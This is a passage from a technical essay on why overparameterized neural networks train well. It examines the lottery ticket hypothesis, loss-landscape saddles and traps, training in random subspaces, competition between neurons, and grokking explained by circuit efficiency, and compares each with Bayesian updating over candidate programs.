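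Duplicating the unit, with half of the output weight on each copy, lets w₂ change to δ in one copy and to −δ in the other. The harmful changes cancel, so the combined output is x₁² + δ²x₂² and the total error is 1 − 2δ² + 3δ⁴. At δ = 0.1 the error is 0.98, compared with 1.06 for the single unit. Further training can lower it to 0.4, the minimum for any number of such units.

### Where the larger network can still get stuck

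The general rule depends on how the copies divide the output weight. Let one copy have a fraction g of it, and move the copies' input weights apart by a distance s while keeping their weighted average fixed. For small s, the total squared error changes by about

g(1 − g) × h × s².

The number h adds up, over the training examples, the network's error times the curvature of the unit's contribution in the direction of the move. In the example, h is −2 in the direction of w₂. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out what follows for smooth units in a network with one hidden layer and one output. Starting from a local minimum with some error left, there are three main cases:

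- If h is positive in some directions and negative in others, every division of the output weight gives a saddle.
- If h is positive in all directions, the larger network has a local minimum when g is between 0 and 1, and a saddle otherwise.
- If h is negative in all directions, it has a saddle when g is from 0 to 1, and a local minimum otherwise.

So not every minimum becomes a saddle. In the last two cases, traps and saddles lie on the same line at the same loss. Shifting output weight from one copy to the other would free a trapped network, but the line is flat, so gradient descent has no slope to follow along it. Splitting a saddle, by contrast, produces only saddles.

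Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends in such traps, using networks of one to five hidden units trained on a function of two inputs. When the units had no added constants, 10% to 30% of runs ended in a trap, but almost none did with added constants, which ordinary networks have. More outputs also help avoid traps. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, prove that with two or more outputs, splitting can give a saddle even when h has the same sign in all directions. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends the original construction to deep networks.

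*Flat Channels to Infinity* also describes channels in the loss landscape, a less obvious place where training can stall. Along a channel, two units' input weights become almost identical while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network seems to have reached a flat minimum. Training reached these channels with substantial probability on every dataset in the study, and more often when the target function was rough.

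Losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in one isn't necessarily bad. The two units together also compute a function that neither could alone. Subtracting φ(z − 0.01) from φ(z + 0.01) and multiplying by 50 gives roughly the slope of φ at z. Two units can therefore have nearly identical input weights without either being redundant.

### A student with one neuron too few

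Martinelli and colleagues illustrate an escape with a student network trained to imitate a fixed teacher network. The teacher has two inputs and four hidden neurons. A student with three hidden neurons settled at a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, and its neurons visibly did not match the teacher's.

The team then went back to the student's starting weights and split its third neuron into two copies with almost equal shares of the output weight. The four-neuron student at first followed nearly the same path as the smaller one, then slowed at about the loss where the smaller one had stopped. There, the tiny difference between the copies began to grow. They took on different roles, and all four neurons converged to the teacher's weights.

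This shows the mechanism clearly, but it is weak evidence that *surplus* neurons help, because three neurons could not reproduce the teacher and the fourth supplied capacity the student needed. Another of the team's examples is a fairer test, because the student's four neurons were enough for the task. That student got stuck at a poor minimum. When the team split one of its neurons at the start, the resulting five-neuron student got past that minimum and reached a lower loss, but ended at another local minimum. The three-neuron result is also sensitive to the learning rates. When the team adjusted them so that the two students' paths coincided exactly, the larger student again escaped, but to a different local minimum.

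### Counting saddles and global minima

One extra neuron may not be enough, so the argument also needs an account of how the whole landscape changes with width. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) count solutions and other critical points at different widths. They assume that a network needs at least r hidden units to reach zero loss, and that only one solution of that size exists, apart from reordering its units. A wider network then has many flat subspaces of parameter settings that reproduce this solution, and many subspaces of critical points that reproduce networks stuck at nonzero loss with fewer than r units.

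The numbers of global-minimum subspaces and saddle subspaces both grow quickly with width, but idle units, whose output weights are zero, add only to the number of global-minimum subspaces. Suppose we add an idle unit with random input weights to a network stuck at a saddle. The network's function stays the same. But if the new unit's output correlates with the remaining errors, changing its output weight immediately lowers the loss, so the network is no longer at a critical point. At zero loss there are no errors left to correct, so the network stays at a global minimum whatever the idle unit's input weights are.

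For a task that needs four hidden units, Şimşek and colleagues' formulas give the following numbers, assuming one stuck solution at each smaller width.

| Hidden units | Saddle subspaces | Global-minimum subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 6 | 603 | 3,720 |

Martinelli and colleagues put the general crossover at about 1.5 times the minimum width. In networks with several hidden layers, whichever kind of subspace is more common in a single layer becomes more dominant. Some of the "saddle" subspaces also contain the traps described above.

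In experiments, wider networks also reach low loss more often. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a four-unit teacher network. Students with five hidden units reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starts, while students with 45 hidden units did so consistently. Martinelli and colleagues trained students to imitate a 30-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. Students slightly wider than the teacher usually ended at a relatively high loss and only occasionally at a low one. As width increased, more students reached a low loss, and the loss of the rest gradually fell.

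But the number of subspaces doesn't measure the probability of reaching one. A single global minimum with a huge basin could matter more than a thousand saddles, or the reverse. The formulas also leave out critical points that don't come from duplicated units. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also criticize the lottery picture for treating a count of subnetworks as a measure of success, and the same caution should apply to a count of subspaces.

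The benefit of idle units also has an exception. Many networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero. If a new unit of this kind outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its weights have no effect, and Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the old minimum remains a minimum. Extra units help only if at least some of them give a nonzero output on the training data.

### Training in a random slice

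If extra weights make good solutions easier to reach, training should succeed even when the weights can move in only a few directions. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, tested this on image networks. For a network with D weights, they drew d random directions and let training adjust only how far to move along each one:

θ = θ₀ + Az,

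where the columns of A are the random directions and z holds the d adjustable numbers. Each direction changes all the weights together, so the method doesn't single out any subnetwork.

For a given target accuracy, the chance of success rose sharply from near zero to near one as d passed a threshold. Reaching higher accuracy took more directions, but the threshold was still a small fraction of the number of weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the three networks had 25,600, 66,500 and 272,500 weights, and the largest d in the study was 4,096.

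Larsen and colleagues explain the threshold geometrically. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but almost always hits a plane, because the dimensions of the line and the plane add up to three. Similarly, a random d-dimensional slice is likely to hit the region of low loss if d plus the region's effective dimension, measured from the starting weights, exceeds D, the total number of weights. If 1,000 directions are enough for a network of 25,600 weights, the region must have an effective dimension of about 24,600. Low-loss settings then extend so widely that training doesn't need to find any particular weights.

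This account fits well with the redundancy reading. Idle and duplicate units enlarge the low-loss region, so the weights that engineers later prune may be the ones that made the region easy to reach. It also explains why a network that starts at the smaller size learns less well, which redundancy alone could not explain. Training 1,000 numbers in a random slice of a large network's weight space is very different from training a network of 1,000 weights, because the large network still uses all its weights to compute its output.

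Choosing the directions from a completed training run reduced the number needed much further. Larsen and colleagues took the main directions in which the weights had moved during ordinary training, reset the weights to their starting values, and trained again along those directions only. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy, depending on the network and the images. As with a pruning mask, most of the reduction comes from information gained in the full run.

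### Winning tickets as good starting points

In the landscape reading, a small network has a few good basins among many poor ones, and a random starting point usually lands in a poor one. Martinelli and colleagues suggest that a winning ticket is a starting point inside one of the rare good basins. Training the large network finds a good solution because its landscape is easier, and pruning then removes the dimensions the solution doesn't need. This would explain why nobody has found an easy way to get good tickets without first training the large network. It also fits the observation that a ticket's weights still move a long way during training, since a basin can extend far from its minimum.

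The shape of the loss landscape may also explain why larger networks need their weights rewound to their values from slightly after the start of training. Larsen and colleagues found that training normally for a few steps before choosing the random slice reduced the number of directions needed for high accuracy, presumably because the low-loss region is closer by then and easier to hit. They suggest that rewinding may work similarly.

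Lottery tickets did no better than random slices with a similar number of adjustable weights or directions, except in the smallest network on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained for only two passes through the data before pruning, so this comparison may underestimate what better tickets can do.

Frankle and Carbin's original experiment on handwritten digits also fits this explanation poorly, because even heavily pruned networks trained from new random weights fitted the training images perfectly. In that experiment, a "good basin" would have to be one that leads quickly to a solution that generalizes, and escape dimensions don't explain why some solutions generalize better than others.

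### Many solutions with the same loss

Martinelli and colleagues consider only whether training succeeds, not whether the network generalizes. The distinction matters because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. In Woodworth and colleagues' model, for example, runs with large and tiny starting weights reached different solutions on the same landscape. Both runs fitted the training example because the landscape had no bad minima, but the starting weights determined which function each run learned.

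An easy landscape also does not rule out rival circuits within one network. Suppose two circuits, with outputs p and q, agree on every training example, and the network's output is cp + (1 − c)q. The loss is then the same for every value of c, so the training data don't favor either circuit. If the circuits disagree on new examples, the loss on those examples depends on c, and further training can give more weight to the circuit that predicts better. That would look much like the reweighting of hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture.

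The two readings differ on where rival circuits come from. In the student network, the two copies of the split neuron computed the same function at first and diverged only during training. If rival circuits form this way, training builds them, and the random starting weights didn't already contain them as complete programs.

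## Whether subnetworks train independently of the rest of the network

If a network contains complete candidate programs from the start, what happens to each one should depend mainly on the candidate itself. Solomonoff's mixture meets this condition exactly. In the earlier example, the odds between programs A and B were 0.38 to 1 after 20 symbols. Adding a third program would have reduced both their shares without changing those odds or either program's forecasts.

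A subnetwork's training depends on the rest of the network because both contribute to the same output. Suppose the right answer for some input is 1 and a subnetwork outputs 0.2. If the subnetwork is trained alone, gradient descent raises its output. But if the other neurons add 1.2, the total is 1.4, so gradient descent lowers the subnetwork's output, even though this moves it further from 1. In networks with several hidden layers, the other neurons also change the signals the subnetwork receives.

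How much this interference matters is an empirical question, and Martinelli and colleagues ran three tests of it.

### Adding a neuron to a winning start

The first test again used student networks that imitate a teacher with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Of 100 four-neuron students with random starting weights, seven reached practically zero loss. Martinelli and colleagues treated these seven sets of starting weights as winning tickets.

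They then copied each winning start into 30 networks with five hidden neurons, giving the fifth neuron different random weights in each. Only about 65% of these networks succeeded, so a winning start didn't guarantee success. The failed networks could have solved the task by setting the fifth neuron's output weight to zero, but training didn't find that solution or any other perfect one.

So a ticket can fail because of the other neurons in the network. But 65% is far above the 7% success rate of random four-neuron starts, and adding a fifth random neuron probably wouldn't close that gap by itself, so the starting weights of the original four neurons still seem to matter a lot.

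The result helps explain how the lottery ticket hypothesis can be true while the conjecture is false. Frankle and Carbin's procedure picks a subnetwork after training, once the weights it deletes have become small. Martinelli and colleagues point out that this guarantees both that the subnetwork can learn the task alone and that the rest of the network ended up with little influence. The conjecture relies only on the subnetwork's ability to learn alone, and nothing guarantees that the rest of the network has little influence at the random start.

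### Regrowing pruned connections

The second test used a more realistic network, with six convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The team found tickets by removing a fifth of the remaining weights in each of 21 rounds, starting from five random initializations. They then restored a random half of the deleted weights and trained the enlarged network.

In one version, they chose the restored connections' starting values to do as much harm as possible. They computed the gradient that the ticket would follow alone, then adjusted the restored values for 5,000 steps so that the ticket's gradient in the enlarged network pointed as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. The adjustment targeted only the first training step, and everything after that was ordinary training.

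The enlarged networks were less accurate than the tickets alone at nearly every level of pruning. The exceptions were the most heavily pruned tickets, which did better after the regrowth, probably because it added so much capacity. If a ticket keeps 3% of the weights, restoring half of the deleted connections adds about 16 times as many weights as the ticket has, which can outweigh the harm those connections do.

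In the other version, the restored connections had ordinary random values. These networks did as well as the tickets alone, or slightly better.

Martinelli and colleagues are right that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a winning ticket guarantees success. But the random version is closer to what happens in practice, because nobody chooses a network's starting weights to oppose one of its subnetworks. Choosing them that way could also make the restored weights larger, which may cause separate problems. Someone who thinks the network holds separate candidates can fairly say that its tickets still work when the weights around them are random.

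The random version's accuracy doesn't show that the ticket was responsible for it, though, because the enlarged network could have reached the same accuracy by using the restored connections.

### How quickly failure falls with width

If tickets are like lottery tickets, the chance that all of them lose should fall very quickly as a network grows. Suppose a four-neuron network fails with probability p₀. A network with m hidden neurons contains (m choose 4) subnetworks of that size. If any one winner is enough, and the subnetworks succeed or fail independently, then

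P(the full network fails) ≤ p₀^(m choose 4).

A network of five neurons has 5 four-neuron subnetworks, a network of six has 15, and a network of seven has 35. Counting subsets of connections instead of neurons gives far larger numbers. With two inputs and one output, each neuron has three connections, not counting its bias. A four-neuron network therefore has 12 connections and a five-neuron network has 15, so the five-neuron network has (15 choose 12) = 455 subnetworks with 12 connections.

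Martinelli and colleagues tested this prediction on a second teacher network, training 4,000 students at each width from four to seven neurons. Failures became less common as width increased, but far more slowly than the formula predicts, whether one counts neurons or connections.

They also tried two more conservative ways of counting. One counts only subnetworks that share no neurons, so doubling the width gives two tickets instead of 70. The other treats single neurons as the independent candidates. Each neuron has the same chance of learning one useful feature, and the network succeeds if at least four neurons do. The table shows each rule's predictions, assuming for illustration that four-neuron networks fail 90% of the time.

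| Hidden neurons | Failures if only separate subnetworks count | Failures if single neurons are independent | Failures if all four-neuron subnetworks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 88% | 72% | 59% |
| 6 | 85% | 53% | 21% |
| 7 | 83% | 37% | 2.5% |

The measured failure rates fell between the predictions of the two gentler rules.

This is good evidence against the popular argument that large networks succeed because the number of subnetworks grows so rapidly with size. It is weaker evidence about interference during training, because the formula could fail even without interference. Any two four-neuron subnetworks of a five-neuron network share at least three neurons, so their results would be closely related even if the rest of the network affected neither.

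Martinelli and colleagues don't claim that the lottery properties never hold. They mention cases where treating units separately may be justified, such as networks with linear units or inputs that don't overlap. They leave open whether a stricter definition of a ticket could make the metaphor accurate.

### When training settles on a solution

If the random starting weights determined which candidate would win, training twice from the same weights should give the same winner. To test something close to this, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order and, for many of the networks, different random changes to the images.

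To compare the two results, they looked at the straight line between the final weights W₁ and W₂. Each point on the line is a network with weights

αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the error stays flat along the line, the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning roughly that they lie in the same valley of the loss landscape. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them. The team called the network stable at step k if the barrier was lower than two percentage points of error.

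Only LeNet was stable from its random start. For the larger networks, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, but all of them became stable later in training, as the table shows. The subnetworks in the last column were produced by pruning the networks severely and rewinding the remaining weights to the stated point.

| Network and images | Full network becomes stable | Pruned subnetwork becomes stable |
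|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | at the start | at the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% of the way through training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, which might have explained the pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for a full run, and the results were practically the same.

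At these levels of pruning, a subnetwork matched the full network only if it was stable. This explains why, under standard settings, only LeNet's tickets work from their random initialization. Lower learning rates and warmup, which Frankle and Carbin had needed to find tickets in larger networks, also made those subnetworks stable at initialization.

The result is some evidence against the idea that a large network's random start already contains the winning subnetwork. For the larger networks, the order of the examples and the changes to the images determined which valley training reached. By contrast, a Bayesian mixture whose programs score each example separately ends with the same weights whatever the order of the examples, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors.

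A loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks shows that the two runs arranged their weights differently, but the runs may still have learned similar functions. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights can still produce a useless network. Researchers have also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks.

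### What a mask tells the next round of training

A mask comes from the end of training, but the next round applies it to weights from near the beginning. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses geometry to explain what useful information the mask carries back. In a network with three weights, a mask that deletes the third restricts training to the plane where that weight is zero. In a larger network, every mask similarly restricts training to a flat slice of the space of weights.

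A trained network is surrounded by a region of other weight settings that perform about as well, with no rise in error between them and the trained network. Paul and colleagues found that a round of pruning succeeds when the slice of weight space allowed by the new mask cuts through this region. Training from the rewound weights then ends inside the region. When pruning removes too many weights, the slice appears to miss the region, and the retrained network performs worse.

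The point of rewinding matters here too. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to the random start or to step 250 produced successive pruned networks that had barriers between them and didn't match the full network. Rewinding to step 2,000 produced networks that matched the full network and had no barriers between them. In the early rounds, the pruned network stayed inside the good region even before retraining. In later rounds, pruning moved it out of that region and retraining brought it back.

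This gives subnetworks limited independence. After the first part of training, a network can still train to the same region without the 20% of its weights that would end up smallest. But the procedure uses the end of an earlier run to choose those weights, and subnetworks of the larger networks lack this independence at random initialization.

Pruning a network lightly many times, with retraining in between, also works better in practice than pruning it heavily once. This fits poorly with the idea that one fixed subnetwork was responsible for the network's performance all along, since a single heavy pruning might then reveal it. Paul and colleagues found that retraining rearranges the weights so that new ones become small enough to remove. Each round's subnetwork is contained in the previous one, but which weights it keeps depends partly on the retraining between rounds.

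The region can also shift over many rounds. On ImageNet, each matching network was connected to the next, but a barrier separated the first from the last.

### Tickets that relearn an old solution

A ticket that returns to the same region probably learns a similar function, but returning there doesn't prove it. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared the functions directly in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*. They rewound the surviving weights of a trained and pruned network to get a ticket, then trained that ticket five times. They also trained five networks with the same mask from random starting weights.

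On handwritten digits, the tickets started at an average distance of 13.6 from the pruned network, compared with 17.5 for the random starts, and ended more than three times closer to it than the random starts did. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with the weights rewound to step 2,000, the tickets ended about five times closer. The straight line from each trained ticket to the pruned network had no barrier, but the line from the networks with random starts did.

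The predictions follow the same pattern. The next table gives the ImageNet results, where disagreement is the share of test images that a model and the original pruned network label differently.

| Models | Average accuracy | Accuracy of five combined | Disagreement with the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tickets | 75.7% | 76.3% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, random start | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
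| Separately trained and pruned networks | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

The last row matters because less accurate models naturally disagree more. The separately pruned networks were as accurate as the tickets but disagreed with the original on far more images. Combining five of them also helped much more than combining five tickets, presumably because their mistakes differed more. Five runs of one ticket are therefore closer to a single hypothesis than to five different ones.

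Evci and colleagues conclude that a ticket succeeds by relearning the solution it came from. They also found that tickets start with weak gradients, much like other sparse networks, so being easier to train in general doesn't seem to explain their success. On their account, a ticket can keep only the signs of its starting weights and still work because the change is small enough to leave it in the same basin.

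This evidence is compatible with a version of the separate-candidates reading. If one subnetwork had been responsible for what the full network learned, retraining it alone should lead to a similar function. The same result would appear if the whole network had found the solution together and the mask only marked where it was. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it begins after the solution exists.

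The mask also doesn't fully describe the ticket. In their toy network that learns logical formulas, Bebchuk and Shavit found that the counterpart of a ticket is a mask together with its starting values. They could examine the features directly, and they describe a ticket as a set of places in feature space that begin close to the codes the network will eventually use. Deleting the other weights changes the whole pattern of features, because each feature sums contributions from many weights. On this account, a lucky start is already near something useful, but how training picks it out remains an open question.

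### A race between neurons

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) proposes a mechanism that is probably the best case for selection during ordinary training, though the candidates are single neurons instead of subnetworks. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer, trained from very small weights to sort inputs into two classes. Each hidden neuron replaces negative values with zero, so it responds to only some of the examples.

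For each neuron, the vector γ is the average of the examples the neuron responds to, each weighted by the network's remaining error on it. The weight is positive if a stronger response from the neuron would reduce that error and negative if it would increase it. The direction of γ is the neuron's target direction, and its length ‖γ‖ measures how strongly training pulls the neuron. At the start of training, the network gives both classes a probability of about one half, so the error is about the same on every example.

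Training can turn a neuron's weight vector towards the target or lengthen it. The ratio of turning to lengthening is proportional to the tangent of the angle δ between the weight vector and the target. The tangent is 5.7 at 80 degrees and 0.18 at 10 degrees, so the vector mostly turns when it is badly aligned and mostly lengthens when it is well aligned.

Let u be the length of the neuron's incoming weights and v the length of its outgoing weights. With λ now standing for the learning rate, they grow at the rates

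du/dt = λ‖γ‖ cos δ × v and dv/dt = λ‖γ‖ cos δ × u.

These equations keep u² − v² constant. If both lengths start very small, they soon become nearly equal, and each then grows in proportion to its own size. Over a period in which γ and δ hardly change, this gives

u(t) = u(0) × exp(λ‖γ‖ cos δ × t).

Now take two neurons, a and b, with the same starting length and the same target. Dividing one formula by the other gives

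u_a / u_b = exp(λ‖γ‖(cos δ_a − cos δ_b)t).

If λ‖γ‖ is 1, the cosines are 0.95 and 0.80, and t is 20, the exponent is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so neuron a's weights become about 20 times as long as neuron b's. A neuron's effect on the output depends on the product of u and v, which makes its effect about 400 times as large. (Pinson's main text uses the smaller exponent for this product, but the equations in the appendix imply the larger one.)

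The growth nearly stops as neuron a fits the examples, because the errors shrink and so does γ for every neuron with the same target. If λ‖γ‖ falls to 0.01, another 20 units of time increase the ratio by only 3%. By then neuron b has lost most of its gradient and stays small, so pruning by size removes it.

The factor of 20 depends heavily on the assumption that the angles stay fixed. Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds a multiple of γ to the incoming weights. This lengthens the part that points along the target and leaves the sideways part as it was, so both neurons soon point almost straight at the target and grow at the same rate. If u and v start equal and γ stays constant, the ratio of lengths levels off at

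(1 + 0.95) / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 1.08.

The better-aligned neuron stays ahead, but in this simple case its lead stops compounding early. The gap would be larger only if the other neuron started out worse or something else kept the two neurons apart.

### The race in a network of 250 neurons

Pinson tested the account by training a network with 250 hidden neurons to separate airplanes and cats from cars and birds in grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. With 200 images and very small starting weights, the results fitted the theory well. Just before the loss fell, better-aligned neurons had grown much larger, and a neuron's alignment at that point predicted its final size. Even its alignment at random initialization predicted its final size fairly well.

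Many neurons also ended up pointing the same way. Pinson merged nearly identical neurons until 150 were left, and the loss rose by only 0.1%. So the race produces some of the duplicate neurons that the redundancy reading describes.

The pattern weakened when the starting weights were a more usual size. Early alignment still correlated with final size, but the exponential growth was less clear, and merging neurons now affected the loss. The pattern was even less clear with 2,000 images. Pinson calls this network underparameterized, which seems wrong because it has about 256,000 weights for 2,000 images. Pinson also gives a better explanation, which is that a more varied task has more target directions, so fewer neurons compete for each one.

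Different groups of neurons also compete at different speeds. In the first experiment, the neurons that favored one class developed slightly more slowly than those that favored the other. Pruning by size early in training could delete a slow group before its neurons had begun to compete. Once the loss falls, the target directions can change, so a neuron that was badly aligned may catch up.

Martinelli and colleagues object that the mathematics holds only if each neuron responds to the same examples throughout the period. As a neuron turns, it may stop responding to some examples and start responding to others, which changes its target. Pinson answers that neurons with similar starting directions respond to similar examples, turn towards similar targets and so come to respond to the same set of examples until the loss drops. This is plausible for small starting weights, but Pinson presents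 it as a conjecture, and it covers only the early part of training.

Martinelli and colleagues also object that a single neuron is not what Frankle and Carbin meant by a ticket. They are right, and the difference is more than terminology. Each neuron in Pinson's network detects one direction in the input, and the network needs the winners of several races to do the task, so no single winner is a complete candidate program.

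### How the race differs from Bayesian updating

The formula for the race looks a lot like Bayes' rule. In a mixture, the odds of program B against program A after n symbols are the starting odds multiplied by

exp(n × (average log-probability from B − average log-probability from A)).

In the earlier example, B gave each symbol a probability of 0.9 and A gave it 0.8, so their natural log probabilities differed by about 0.118 per symbol. Under both rules, a small, steady difference in merit leads to an exponential difference in weight.

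But as in the earlier model with fixed candidates, a neuron's own fit determines its growth only at first. Once a third neuron fits the data, it removes the error that a and b were both correcting, and the ratio between a and b stops changing. A neuron that would have grown the most in a small network can therefore be outgrown in a larger one that contains a better-aligned neuron. The five-neuron experiment showed the same kind of dependence.

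The mixture also keeps updating after its forecasts become good. After 100 symbols, B leads by about 33,000 to 1 and the mixture predicts almost exactly as B does, but another 100 symbols would still multiply the lead by about 130,000. In the race, however, good predictions stop the updating, so a neuron's final size depends partly on how early it arrived.

Training also changes the candidates themselves. Programs A and B do not change their forecasts when their odds change, whereas training turns neurons a and b towards the same target and makes them more alike. The neurons that lose stay near their starting values, so training can still use them if new errors appear, somewhat as a mixture can return to a program whose odds had fallen. But that program would have been making its own forecasts all along, while the neuron would have to turn towards whatever error the others had left.

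## Whether trained networks hold rival algorithms that are weighted by evidence

Candidates larger than the neurons in Pinson's race appear later in training. In several small networks, researchers have found two solutions to the same task that seem to coexist, with one gaining influence as the other fades. This outwardly resembles Bayesian updating between two programs, but to count as a Solomonoff-like mixture, the solutions would still have to exist before training, be complete and gain influence by predicting well.

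### Two solutions in one network

In grokking, accuracy on new examples jumps suddenly, often to 100%, long after the network has fitted its training data.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined networks as this happened. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples. To find out which neurons mattered, the team deleted as many as it could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new examples jumped. By the end of training, three of the five runs needed six neurons and the other two needed eight.

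Those sizes are plausible for a small, exact program. Three numbers of this kind have eight combinations, and a separate neuron can detect each one. Merrill and colleagues also describe a design that needs only six neurons. A four-neuron design exists, but none of the runs produced it.

The final subnetwork is therefore complete, because it reproduces the full network's predictions alone. But its neurons couldn't do this until around the jump, and until shortly before the jump their weights were about the same average size as those of randomly chosen neurons. The neurons behind the earlier solution then shrank towards zero, so the network did not retain that solution.

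The earlier solution sometimes did more than look up memorized answers. The team also trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Before the jump, a network's accuracy on new addition problems matched the share it could answer by swapping the two numbers in a memorized problem, so it had apparently already learned that a + b = b + a. Accuracy was near zero on division, where swapping doesn't work.

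Accumulating evidence can't explain the switch in the first experiment. The task is a form of parity, and about 25 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right three positions. A Bayesian mixture of all the three-position rules would therefore finish learning early in its first pass through the data. If the mixture also contained lookup tables that fit all the examples, their odds against the rule would stay fixed after the first pass, because repeating the same examples adds no evidence. But the network changed its solution long after it had fitted every example.

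### What each solution costs in weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimizes

prediction loss + (μ/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where the norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that classifies inputs gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. On this account, a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both add to the scores. Larger scores for the right answers lower the prediction loss, but they take larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small norm.

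Once the network fits its training data, it can still lower its total loss by shifting norm from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a toy model with two fixed lookup tables and an adjustable weight on each. Both tables were right on the training examples, but only one was right on new examples. The model grokked when the generalizing table was more efficient and slower to learn. It generalized at once when both tables were equally fast to learn, and never generalized when the generalizing table was less efficient.

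Varma and colleagues prove that, in their model, the penalty can lead either to a blend of the two tables or to the use of only one. Suppose the right answer needs a total score of 10. To produce a score of 1, the generalizing table needs a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2. If each table's norm grows in proportion to its score, using only the generalizing table gives a squared norm of 100. Splitting the score 8 to 2 gives 64 + 16 = 80, so the blend has the smaller penalty. In a deeper network, scores grow faster than weights. If a table's score grows as the fourth power of its norm, the generalizing table alone has a squared norm of √10 ≈ 3.2, while the same split gives √8 + 4√2 ≈ 8.5, so using one table has the smaller penalty.

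Because the tables predict the training labels equally well in both cases, a Bayesian mixture would keep their prior odds. Weight decay instead changes their shares according to the weight norm each requires.

### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit has to store more for every new training example, but a generalizing circuit already gets new examples right. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorizing would become less efficient as the dataset grew, while generalizing would stay equally efficient. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits would be as efficient as each other.

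They tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorize, and others on large datasets, which made them rely almost entirely on the generalizing algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, but the generalizing networks did not.

Program length in Solomonoff's mixture gives a similar threshold. A label with 113 possible values takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a lookup table for 100 examples takes about 680 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it is shorter than the table once there are more than about 147 examples. The norm therefore acts somewhat like program length, which is the best reason to think something like a simplicity prior affects which circuit the network uses.

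The theory also predicted a surprising effect called ungrokking. The researchers trained a network on all 12,769 addition problems until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other problems fell to near zero. As the theory predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

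Ungrokking is hard to describe as updating on evidence, because the generalizing circuit still gave the correct answer for every remaining example. A Bayesian mixture that had learned from all 12,769 problems would retain what it had learned, but the network needed continued training on enough of them to keep generalizing. It also had to form a new memorizing circuit for the subset, since its earlier training had not required one.

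Near the critical dataset size, a blend of the two circuits should give middling accuracy. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended there, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues speculate that these runs moved through a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient but slower to learn than the one before.

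This work comes closest to finding two complete rival algorithms, because each circuit can produce answers for the whole task. But a memorizing circuit encodes particular training labels, so a random network would contain it only by chance. And in modular addition, the generalizing circuit develops mostly after the network has fitted its training data.

### Does cost or speed determine the winner?

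Networks can also grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes networks that learned modular addition without weight decay and whose total norm rose as they began to generalize.

Copying the norm of a successful run isn't enough to make a network generalize either. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes runs that generalized with the help of an extra training signal. Without that signal, none of 15 runs generalized, even with the same starting weights and the same sequence of norms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that successful runs finished training with norms of 13.1–26.7 and unsuccessful runs with norms of 35.6–150, but the two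 groups still overlapped after 300 passes through the data.

These results count less against the efficiency account than they might seem to, because the account concerns how the norm is divided between circuits, which can't be determined from the total norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests a compromise in which circuit formation determines what the network learns and the norm determines when it generalizes, although the paper did not manipulate the circuits directly.

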